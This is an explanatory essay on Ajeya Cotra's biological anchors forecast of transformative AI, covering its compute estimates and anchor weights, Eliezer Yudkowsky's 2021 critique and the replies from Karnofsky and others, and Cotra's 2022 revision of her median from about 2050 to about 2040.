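# Why the authors of the biological anchors forecast shortened their AI timelines, and whether they conceded anything to MIRI

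## What did the biological anchors authors forecast before they changed their minds?

The biological anchors report forecasts when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released it as a draft in September 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI by comparing it with biological quantities, chiefly the processing that a human brain does, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. She gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050, and in August 2022 she moved that date to about 2040. By 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible.

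Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funds work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. Holden Karnofsky was its co-CEO in 2021 and drew on Cotra's work in his own forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans. In December 2021 he published a long essay that rejected Cotra's method and argued that her dates were too late. Cotra and Karnofsky have since shortened their timelines, and people who followed the exchange still disagree about how much credit Yudkowsky deserves for the change.

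### What counts as transformative AI

Cotra forecast when transformative AI, or TAI, would arrive. She told the podcast host Daniel Filan that TAI meant a program, or set of programs, with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She measured this impact as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to about 32%.

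The definition doesn't specify how the software works. Many people in the field prefer to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do everything a human can do, and do it as well. Cotra thought a system could fall somewhat short of AGI and still transform the economy if it made up for its gaps with superhuman skill elsewhere. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), used a looser phrase, "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and focused on AI that could automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress. AGI, automated science and tenfold growth could arrive at different times, so a forecast from 2020 and one from 2026 may be about different events.

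For the calculation, Cotra narrowed the target further to a single trained model that would set off the transition if people deployed many copies of it. She used the year in which somebody could afford to train that model as a proxy for when TAI would arrive. She told Filan that TAI might arrive earlier, if several specialised models did the job together, or later, if developers had the computing power but lacked suitable data and training environments.

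### The compute that training would take

Forecasts of this general kind go back to the 1990s. Cotra associated them with Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, who expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as the brain could be bought for about $1,000 or $10,000. The predicted dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these forecasts left out the largest expense. The computer would also need the right program, and finding it by training costs far more than running it.

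She began with the speed of the brain, relying on a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. His central estimate was 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps by a computer, per second. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, fires about once a second and does the equivalent of one to ten operations each time. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so computation inside the neurons probably adds little. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a walk-through of the report, gives Carlsmith's estimate a wide range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

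Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, estimating that a transformative model would run at roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Human designs have often performed about a hundred times worse than their evolved counterparts, as with cameras and eyes. She reduced that hundredfold adjustment to about tenfold because a transformative model would not have to match everything a brain does.

A model of that size has a vast number of parameters, or adjustable values, and Cotra used trends in machine learning to estimate how many data points it takes to set them. The compute needed also depends on how long the model must run to get each data point. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback on that word immediately, while a model that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, may have to play for ten minutes before it gets a result, and the whole game supplies a single data point. Cotra called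 the time it takes to get feedback the effective horizon length. She measured it in subjective seconds, each being the time a model needs to process as much as a person does in a second. For the same number of data points, training with feedback every ten minutes takes 600 times as much compute as training with feedback every second.

Astral Codex Ten compresses this part of the report into a formula: training takes about H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the horizon. Nobody knew what H a transformative model would need. Cotra therefore set up three versions of the estimate, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide by a research group that tracks AI trends, lays out as bands:

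- Short horizon: 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds.
- Medium horizon: 1,000 to a million, or about 17 minutes to 12 days.
- Long horizon: a million to a billion, or about 12 days to 32 years.

The logarithmic midpoints of these bands are about 30 seconds, nine hours and one year, for which the formula gives 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Published figures vary around these values, apparently because people round differently or use a different part of the band. Cotra spoke to Filan of a span from 10³¹ to 10³⁸, "very roughly speaking", while Astral Codex Ten uses the bottom of each band, which gives 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶.

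These three estimates are the neural network anchors. Cotra added three others that draw less on current machine learning and more on biology. The lifetime anchor equates the computation needed for training with what a human brain does while growing up, which is about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second over some 30 years). She raised this to a median of 10²⁸, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones and partly because somebody would probably have stumbled on TAI already if it took so little computation. Both figures circulate because Alexander prints the unadjusted 10²⁴. For the evolution anchor, she counted the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived since neurons first appeared. She multiplied roughly 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each, assuming that the average animal is a nematode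 worm. The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and that learns over a horizon of years.

The medians in the table below come from Epoch AI. The weights are the probabilities Cotra gave to each anchor, and they come from Astral Codex Ten. The table shows Epoch AI's weights for the short and long horizons in brackets, because it swaps the two.

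| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 20% (15%) |
| Genome | Brain-like compute, genome-sized parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
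| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% (20%) |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the last tenth for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra told Filan that weighting the anchors was the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of the criticism she had received by then concerned it. She started from equal weights, then marked down the lifetime anchor, because models had always needed more experience than humans to learn a task, and the genome anchor, because the few attempts at anything like it had not worked well. She also took some probability away from scenarios in which TAI was already very cheap, because somebody would surely have bought it if it cost a million dollars. She thought the absence of TAI was little evidence against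 a price of $30 billion. These choices hardly moved the median, but they changed the probability of TAI within five or ten years, the part of the distribution that Open Philanthropy cared about most.

### The year in which somebody could pay

The rest of the calculation concerns money and depends on three trends. The first is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra had a study of image-recognition systems in which the compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a harder and less familiar problem, so she assumed a halving every two to three years, up to a limit that differed by anchor. She also assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years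 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

The genome anchor, for example, puts the training requirement at 10³³ FLOP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the training run would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times the world's yearly output. If the requirement falls tenfold per decade, or roughly by half every three years, and prices fall as Cotra assumed, training an equivalent model in 2041 takes about 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP and costs around $235 billion. The largest budget grows from $1 billion in 2025 to $256 billion in 2041. It would still have been too small in 2040, so on these figures 2041 is the first year it covers the cost.

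Cotra used probability distributions instead of single numbers. Each anchor gave a distribution of possible compute requirements, and she weighted these and combined them into one. Her model's probability of TAI by a given year was the share of the combined distribution that the largest budget could cover by then.

### The result, and how firmly she held it

According to Epoch AI, the model gave about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability passed 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded the second date to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. The 50% date is also sometimes given as 2053, and Karnofsky put it at about 2055 in his summary. A difference of a year or two matters little because, as Cotra told Filan, the model's estimates of the compute requirement span about 22 orders of magnitude.

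*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the original forecast as roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Cotra wrote that these numbers had been close to her all-things-considered view, not just the model's output. Other ways of thinking about the question had given her little reason to depart from them, although her probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" from day to day. Her 2022 revision was therefore a change in her beliefs as well as in the model's settings. She had done most of the work on the original forecast between May 2019 and July 2020, a period that began three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 and ended a month after it released GPT-3.

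In her post announcing the *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she wrote that the quantitative estimates were still in flux, that she had not yet incorporated all the feedback she had received, and that the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked readers not to share the headline charts on social media.

Alexander tested how much Cotra's forecast depended on her inputs. Using her public spreadsheet, he gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to the genome anchor, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded in Astral Codex Ten that the changes don't do much. The test is weaker than it looks because some of his changes bring TAI closer and others delay it, so they partly cancel out. Changes in a single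 direction would have moved the date much further.

### Karnofsky's forecasts of 2016 and 2021

In a 2016 blog post, well before Cotra's report, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (TAI) within 20 years at no less than 10%. Cotra cites the post, and it explains why 2036 turns up so often in Open Philanthropy's work. She told Filan that checking this claim was loosely a focus of her project, because a decent chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years would justify spending more on AI risk and making more specific bets, such as work aimed at the institutions likely to build TAI. With no plausible case for TAI within 30 years, the foundation would have leaned towards slower investments like education. Cotra's estimate of a 15% chance by 2036 supported what Open Philanthropy was already assuming.

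In 2021 Karnofsky gave a fuller forecast in *AI Timelines*, putting the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He relied heavily on Cotra's report, which he called the most informative forecast he knew of in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), where he also said that his own best guesses were similar to its results. He also drew on a survey of AI researchers, which implied about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060, and on an Open Philanthropy study that looked only at how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much effort they had put in. That study gave 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His final numbers were a little more cautious than the ones he attributed to Cotra's model, with a median five years later and a probability of two thirds rather than about 80% by the end of the century.

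Karnofsky did not treat Cotra's median as a precise prediction. In a companion essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him and defended the method as a way of setting limits on the date. In his August 2021 summary, three months before Yudkowsky's essay appeared, he wrote that the report seemed to him more likely to put TAI too late than too early, and that its treatment of horizon length was "definitely erring in a conservative direction". He still kept his own dates close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the cautious side with a claim this large.

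## What did Yudkowsky object to in 2021, and how was he answered?

In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a fictional dialogue of about 20,000 words. A character called Eliezer argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, the futurist Ray Kurzweil around 2004, an unnamed person on the internet in 2006 and Open Philanthropy in 2020. Open Philanthropy's lines are Yudkowsky's guesses at how Cotra and her colleagues would defend the report. In one place he leaves their answer blank because he can't predict it.

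The dialogue contains five claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

### Claim 1: the brain's compute says almost nothing about an AI's

Yudkowsky thought that predicting when AGI will arrive from the amount of computation the brain does was as uninformative as predicting it from the brain's power use, which is about 20 watts. Using power looks absurd because people know how neurons and chips use energy and can see how little they have in common. Nobody knows in the same detail how a brain turns computation into intelligence, or how the first AGI will. He argued that anyone who did know would find that the two use computation just as differently.

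He gave some reasons to expect this. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in sequence when it recognises something, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence every second. Fast sequential hardware can imitate slow parallel hardware, but often not the other way round, so some jobs that take a brain a great deal of computation should take a chip much less. Yudkowsky also said the brain was about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, which he took as a sign that evolution had not come close to an optimal design. One commenter disputed that figure, and another replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant to how much computation intelligence needs.

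Yudkowsky was therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind as capable as a human's with less computation than a brain performs, but he did not think this showed when AGI would arrive. He thought that depended on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph to extend only for the first of these.

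Karnofsky replied to the comparison with watts on 23 December 2021. He wrote that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, if they had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation was a better measure. His defence relies on the fact that AI systems have historically performed better with more computation, and it assumes that this pattern continues up to human level. It doesn't require brains and AI systems to work alike.

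### Claim 2: earlier forecasts of this kind failed

In Yudkowsky's telling, Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010 and expected strong AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but there was still no strong AI. Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023. Someone on the internet objected that Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a brain, and instead counted the computation evolution had used to design one. That estimate, about 10⁴³ operations, put AGI far in the future. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a neural network. Yudkowsky thought each new forecaster had changed the biological quantity but repeated the mistake of deriving a date from biology at all.

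Yudkowsky also mocked the forecast's date. The writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away, and the 2020 report gave a median of 2050. Yudkowsky suggested that loosely constrained inputs, such as the speed of algorithmic progress, had allowed Cotra's model to produce an interval that sounds reasonable in any decade.

The history may be less damaging than Yudkowsky suggested. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, discussed Moravec's book in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano read him as forecasting large effects from AI somewhere between those years. Another commenter found that the book puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. If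 they are right, Moravec's forecast had not yet failed in 2021. Christiano also objected that showing a method never works requires comparing it with another method. As far as he could tell, forecasts based on biology had done fairly well against the alternatives.

Karnofsky defended Moravec's forecast even on Yudkowsky's reading of it. He compared it with the common view that transformative AI is nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was much better than that view. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, as he thought Yudkowsky expected, the forecast was extremely good.

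Matthew Barnett, another commenter, compared Platt's rule with past predictions gathered by the research group AI Impacts. At first he thought the data roughly confirmed the rule. Karnofsky doubted this, so Barnett fitted a regression line, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. The line matched the rule poorly and would have predicted that Cotra's report would give a date more than 30 years away. When Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, the match improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The data support only the looser claim that people have long put AGI a few decades away. Bias could explain this pattern, but at some point a forecast of a few decades will be correct.

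### Claim 3: AGI will come from methods that nobody had invented in 2020

Cotra had based her estimate of the required compute on the methods of 2020. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from different methods unless it came very soon, so he thought she had estimated the wrong quantity.

He illustrated the point with earlier changes in the field. Chess programs in 1988 searched through possible moves and needed no long training phase, so Moravec had none to include in his estimate. As late as 2007 the winners of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results by putting far more compute into a single one. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge numbers of examples, then changed what researchers could do with computing power. Yudkowsky was certain that it would not be the last such change,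 and he thought three decades left plenty of time for others. Even a small change could overturn Cotra's calculation without replacing deep learning, for example if mixture-of-experts, a technique for training a network in smaller pieces, turned out to work very well.

Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky checked this rate against the past. He said it implied that techniques from before 2017 could match GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and that techniques from 2006 could play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading player in 2016. He found both implausible. In 2006 researchers could not train very deep networks successfully, and more compute would not have solved the problem.

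Cotra replied in the comments that her compute requirement for a given year allows researchers to develop new techniques. She had imagined a good team, about the size of AlphaGo's, with a very large budget and two to five years to find a solution. On that definition, she thought a team could have matched GPT a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more. This answers the objection, but makes the rate of algorithmic progress hard to measure, because nobody has run the experiment she describes.

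Christiano roughly compared software and hardware progress in chess, using a modern program and Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have let a team win that year while spending about one-fiftieth as much on compute, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level of play, but software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level, which the old algorithms basically can't reach with any amount of compute. The 2015 comparison is the closer guide for forecasting AGI, which requires a level of performance that no existing program has reached.

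That doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, because new algorithms may appear when there is enough compute to make them worthwhile. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, pointed out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour going into AI by only a few, and concluded that compute deserved the most attention in a forecast. Mark Xu proposed that every algorithm improves with compute up to some point and then levels off, and that new algorithms mainly allow the improvement to continue. If researchers find them quickly enough, the growth of compute determines how fast AI improves, even though the methods keep changing. Charlie Steiner objected that software could still alter the compute AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware does.

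Karnofsky doubted that a new approach was likely to dominate by 2040, because deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade. He suspected that researchers had changed approach more often before 2012 because they were making less progress.

### Claim 4: nobody can say when AGI will arrive

Yudkowsky thought people can sometimes foresee an invention but can almost never predict when it will come. He wrote that two years before the first aeroplane and the first nuclear weapon, people still thought they were 50 years away. He advised people to plan on at most two years' warning of AGI, and less if they aren't following the research closely.

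On this view, Cotra's forecast can't be defended by pointing to the width of its distribution. Yudkowsky imagined somebody forecasting the end of the world from the IQ a person needs to destroy it. If nobody knows that IQ, guessing it in several ways and combining the guesses doesn't help. He wanted Open Philanthropy to conclude that its uncertainty was large enough to "throw out this whole deal and start over". He also thought that anyone with a model good enough to produce a median should be able to make bold predictions about the next few years.

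A character called Humbali replied that anyone unsure of their own view should move towards Cotra's, because her distribution is wider. Yudkowsky answered that a forecast can be both spread out and overconfident. Someone whose median is 50,000 years away has a very wide distribution but is about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years. Being unsure therefore gave him no reason to move towards 2050, and he said that Cotra's report had not changed his own estimate at all.

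Daniel Kokotajlo, who used Cotra's framework for his own forecasts, objected that people need probabilities to make decisions such as whether to go to graduate school or which research project to begin. He kept the framework but replaced the six anchors with his own distribution for the compute required, which they partly informed. Adam Shimi, defending Yudkowsky's position as he understood it, replied that nobody could know how much compute was required. With his compromise, Kokotajlo accepted part of claim 1 and rejected claim 4.

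### Claim 5: a median of 2050 is too late

Most of Yudkowsky's objections are not arguments for an earlier date. If the brain's compute is no guide to when AGI will arrive, then 2050 could be too early or too late. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where his Open Philanthropy character points out that he can't dismiss the biological estimate as uninformative and also call it predictably too high. The Eliezer character grants that the objection is partly fair. He replies that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, is very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, but that "from my own model" he also thinks Cotra's "timeline distributions happen to be too long".

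Yudkowsky only sketched that model. He argued that knowledge about building AI accumulates and that researchers have every incentive to find more efficient methods, so the computation required by the most efficient known method keeps falling. For readers who insisted on a biological comparison, he suggested two anchors: the computation evolution used to produce brains, and the computation a single brain performs. People who knew nothing about how to design a mind would need something like the first amount. He said deep learning had already moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the second, and later discoveries would move it further. He admitted that he regarded this as merely a clever argument that might help people who were making a mistake reach a slightly better answer.

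Yudkowsky gave no year of his own, because he thought naming one would make his judgement worse. He acknowledged only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Astral Codex Ten mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Alexander also noticed that the history in claim 2 fits badly with claim 5. Moravec's error, if he made one, was to expect AI too soon. If that error bears on Cotra's forecast at all, it suggests that 2050 is too early. Yudkowsky thought 2050 was too late, so he needed his argument about accumulating knowledge to support that view.

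### Whether the anchors give a latest date

Karnofsky's main answer was that Yudkowsky had attacked a use of the report that its defenders didn't make. Karnofsky had set out his own reading in November 2021, shortly before the dialogue appeared, in his essay on bounding and pinpointing. On that reading, if one very expensive way of building transformative AI would work, the year when somebody can first afford it is a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI will probably have arrived. Developers will take a cheaper way if they find one first. Claim 3 is therefore no objection to this reading, since new and cheaper methods would only bring the date forward.

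In his December reply, Karnofsky quoted several passages that he thought misrepresented the report. In one, the Open Philanthropy character says that AGI will be trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in deep learning, and calls this a key assumption. In another, the character says that the current approach is the one that will, in all probability, produce AGI. Karnofsky contrasted these passages with Cotra's section on other routes to transformative AI, where she had written that once her route was affordable, somebody would plausibly have used either that route or any cheaper one, including one from a different kind of AI. He also objected to the portrayal of the report as "Very Serious" and official. It was still a draft in a set of Google documents, and Open Philanthropy had never promoted it that way.

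The passages he quoted show that Cotra had thought about new methods, but they don't make her median a bound. She wrote that the structure of her approach should make its probabilities too low, but she also listed considerations that pointed the other way, and she decided to treat the result as a rough central estimate. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI around 2025, because data and testing might not be ready. For dates like 2075, she expected it to understate the chance, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. She had also adopted the median as roughly her own, so Yudkowsky's criticism of it as an estimate still applied to her.

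Yudkowsky had anticipated the argument about bounds. His Open Philanthropy character asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the compute required. Yudkowsky replies that it does only if the compute-heavy approach would work at all, and he thought it probably wouldn't. He suspected that if the exact GPT design were scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained with the techniques of the time, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for a future GPT-4.

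Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender, given enough compute and decades to improve the training, though he did not claim that the exact design would succeed. Yudkowsky had called the assumption "not only tentative but probably false", but Karnofsky considered a slightly modified version tentative and probably true. This was their most direct disagreement, and later models could provide evidence on it. Yudkowsky's doubt does not support claim 5, however, because if the compute-heavy route fails and nobody finds another, AGI arrives later than Cotra forecast.

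Karnofsky also wrote that the report offered no positive argument against short timelines held for reasons unrelated to biology. His own case against shorter timelines was mostly that they lacked strong arguments and that, in his view, anyone predicting something so dramatic carries a burden of proof. He argued that the method did not force anyone to a date thirty years ahead, since his own median was about 40 years away and several people he knew who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less.

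### Alexander's verdict

In a February 2022 review of the exchange on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found two of Yudkowsky's arguments most persuasive: that forecasters shouldn't use biological anchors at all, and that sudden changes of method are more realistic than gradual algorithmic progress. He illustrated the worry with an imaginary Victorian scientist who sees that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, so if ships double in length every 18 years, they reach the moon's size in 2052. (Alexander knowingly used a diameter of 350 kilometres for the moon, which is about ten times too small.) The scientist extrapolates a quantity that is easy to measure but overlooks the need to invent rockets.

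Alexander still sided slightly with Cotra. Christiano had compared natural designs with human ones and usually found a gap of no more than a few orders of magnitude, which a forecast with wide error bars can allow for. Alexander was also impressed by Shulman's argument, which he took to mean that the right methods appear once there is enough compute for them. He therefore gave the report some weight, but it hardly changed his expectations, because its predicted date was close to those of the surveys and forecasting sites he already relied on. He also saw little point in moving towards Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky had given no probability distribution and Alexander couldn't think of much he would do differently if he expected AGI earlier.

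### What each claim would lead one to expect

If Cotra or Karnofsky had come to accept one of the five claims, we should see it in how they built their next forecast and in the reasons they gave for it. The right-hand column lists changes that might look like acceptance but that someone who rejects the claim could also make.

| Claim | What an honest reviser who accepted it would do | What the reviser could do without accepting it |
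|---|---|---|
| 1. The brain's compute says almost nothing about an AI's | Drop the anchors and base the date on other evidence | Give the same anchors new weights |
| 2. Earlier forecasts of this kind failed | Treat their failure as a reason to distrust the whole method | Correct one input and run the calculation again |
| 3. AGI will come from new methods | Stop basing the forecast on the compute needed with known methods, and allow for sudden drops in cost | Assume faster but still gradual algorithmic progress |
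| 4. Nobody can say when AGI will arrive | Withdraw the median or put little weight on it, and plan for two years' warning at most | Widen the distribution and go on using its median |
| 5. A median of 2050 is too late | Move the date forward because knowledge accumulates and cheaper methods replace expensive ones | Move the date forward because of new evidence about AI systems, prices or spending |

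An earlier median is therefore weak evidence of agreement with Yudkowsky. Karnofsky had said that he lacked strong arguments for short timelines, so a strong argument could have shortened his timelines even if he still rejected claims 1 to 4. Someone who fully accepted claims 1 and 4 might have stopped giving a median instead of moving it.

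## What did Cotra change in August 2022, and how did she reason?

Cotra published a new forecast in early August 2022, with a median of about 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) linked to it from another forum on 3 August, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader there worried that the title would make people think they were safe until 2040, and suggested adding Cotra's 15% chance of TAI by 2030.

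Cotra had spent most of the two years since her report thinking about AI. She wrote up the new forecast partly because a couple of people had asked for her current view, and she described it as a catalogue of fairly gradual changes in her thinking. She expected the new numbers to be volatile too.

### The old and new distributions

| Probability that TAI has arrived | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast | Years earlier |
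|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 35% | – | 2036 | – |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 |

The later dates moved most, so the forecast also became more concentrated. Her probability of TAI now rose from 10% to 60% over 24 years instead of 32. Cotra warned that this range is not the usual 50% confidence interval, which would run from 25% to 75%. She chose it because the early years matter more and are easier to think about. She expected her probability to rise very slowly after that range, because if TAI had still not arrived, most of the models behind her forecast would probably be wrong and she would fall back on simple priors.

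To describe the size of the change, she compared her odds of TAI by 2036 before and after:

- In 2020 the odds were 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.
- In 2022 they were 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.

The second figure is 3.05 times the first. Under Bayes' rule, new odds equal old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new information if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Cotra's revision therefore implies that what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Information of that strength would move someone from 50% to 75%. She counted the results of further thinking, as well as observations, as new information. She derived the ratio from the two probabilities, so it measures how far she moved and is not a separate reason for moving.

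For TAI by 2050, the ratio is only 1.5. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose by 20 percentage points, but only half of that came from dates after 2050. The rest came from the years between 2036 and 2050.

### Which inputs matter most

The changes Cotra considered most important lowered her estimate of how much compute TAI would require. Others raised her estimate of what a developer could get for its money.

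Daniel Kokotajlo thought the compute requirement was by far the most important input. Commenting on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, an essay by the researcher Rose Hadshar, he wrote that if he replaced Cotra's distribution of compute requirements with one he found reasonable and changed nothing else, the median was about 2030. Hadshar agreed that this input mattered more, but replied that the others were important to anyone who kept Cotra's distribution.

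Hadshar had tested this in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, using forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. She kept Cotra's compute requirements but took the inputs for prices, spending and algorithms from the median answers of the tournament's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. This moved the model's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow much more slowly than Cotra had.

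### A lower bar for transformative AI

When Cotra wrote the report, she imagined that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Such a model would amount to a vast number of extra scientists, and technology would advance explosively. By 2022 she thought a model only had to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering. That would speed up AI development many times over and soon produce systems that could automate the rest of science, with the same explosive result.

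Cotra gave an example in which people would need another ten years, from some date onwards, to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly had AI developers that made the field progress ten times as fast, they would need about one year. She called this an oversimplification. She assumed the tenfold acceleration and the date when the AI developers appear, so the example explains the mechanism but doesn't estimate how much time AI developers would save.

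The change lowers two inputs to the forecast. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and she thought AI development was unusually easy to learn from quick feedback, which shortens the effective horizon. Reducing the model's size reduces training compute more than proportionally. The 2020 report assumed that the number of data points grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. Each data point also takes compute roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so total training compute grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.8. A model a tenth of the size would need about one sixty-third as much compute.

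If Cotra dated TAI to the automation of AI research, part of the shift in her forecast may come from predicting an earlier event. She had told Filan that TAI would make the economy grow ten times faster. Automating AI research would not do this immediately, because the field would still have to build AI scientists, and they would have to invent things that people use. She thought this delay would be short and that the world would become "crazy almost as quickly".

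One commenter objected that her argument treats human labour as the main constraint on AI research, when compute already limits many small experiments and limits work on the largest models even more. The commenter pointed out that recent record scores on two well-known tests came from fairly simple techniques combined with massive compute, and added that if you removed the humans entirely, "the computers still only go as far as they go".

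If a research project spends a fifth of its time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers can make it only five times as fast. A tenfold acceleration is possible only if waiting takes at most a tenth of the time. AI developers might shorten the wait by choosing better experiments or using chips more efficiently. The commenter agreed that human labour held back hardware design and algorithms for large-scale training, but thought models would have less public material to learn this work from. Even a threefold acceleration would turn ten years into a little over three, so the objection doesn't refute Cotra's argument, but it does mean that the time saved depends heavily on a number she had assumed.

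Cotra disagreed with another commenter, who thought that automating AI development sounded like a single decisive ability that would unlock many others. Coding models already helped a little with parts of a researcher's work, and she expected later ones to take on more parts and harder ones. She thought this could happen quickly, but she did not expect a long period of little progress and then a sudden jump.

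### Efficient learning may be unnecessary

In 2020 Cotra's median estimate of the effective horizon was several subjective hours. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills from little experience, as people do, and that training this ability might take a lot of compute. In meta-learning, which trains a model to learn, a single data point might require the model to master a hard video game or a new type of mathematics from scratch and then use what it had learned. Unless researchers found clever shortcuts, she expected each data point to take about as long as a person needs to learn the skill.

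She saw little evidence over the next two years that this kind of training could take much less compute than she had thought. Some people pointed to language models, which can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, such as English sentences followed by French translations. Cotra replied that a bilingual person would understand that task immediately, so models' success at it is little evidence about skills that take people a long time to learn.

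Others cited EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learned how a game behaves from a couple of hours of play. Cotra compared it with a person who is only trying to see what is going on in the game, which she thought would take 15 to 60 seconds. A commenter found the comparison unfair because that person already has years of experience with moving objects. Cotra said she would count it as evidence if a model that had trained on many games learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours.

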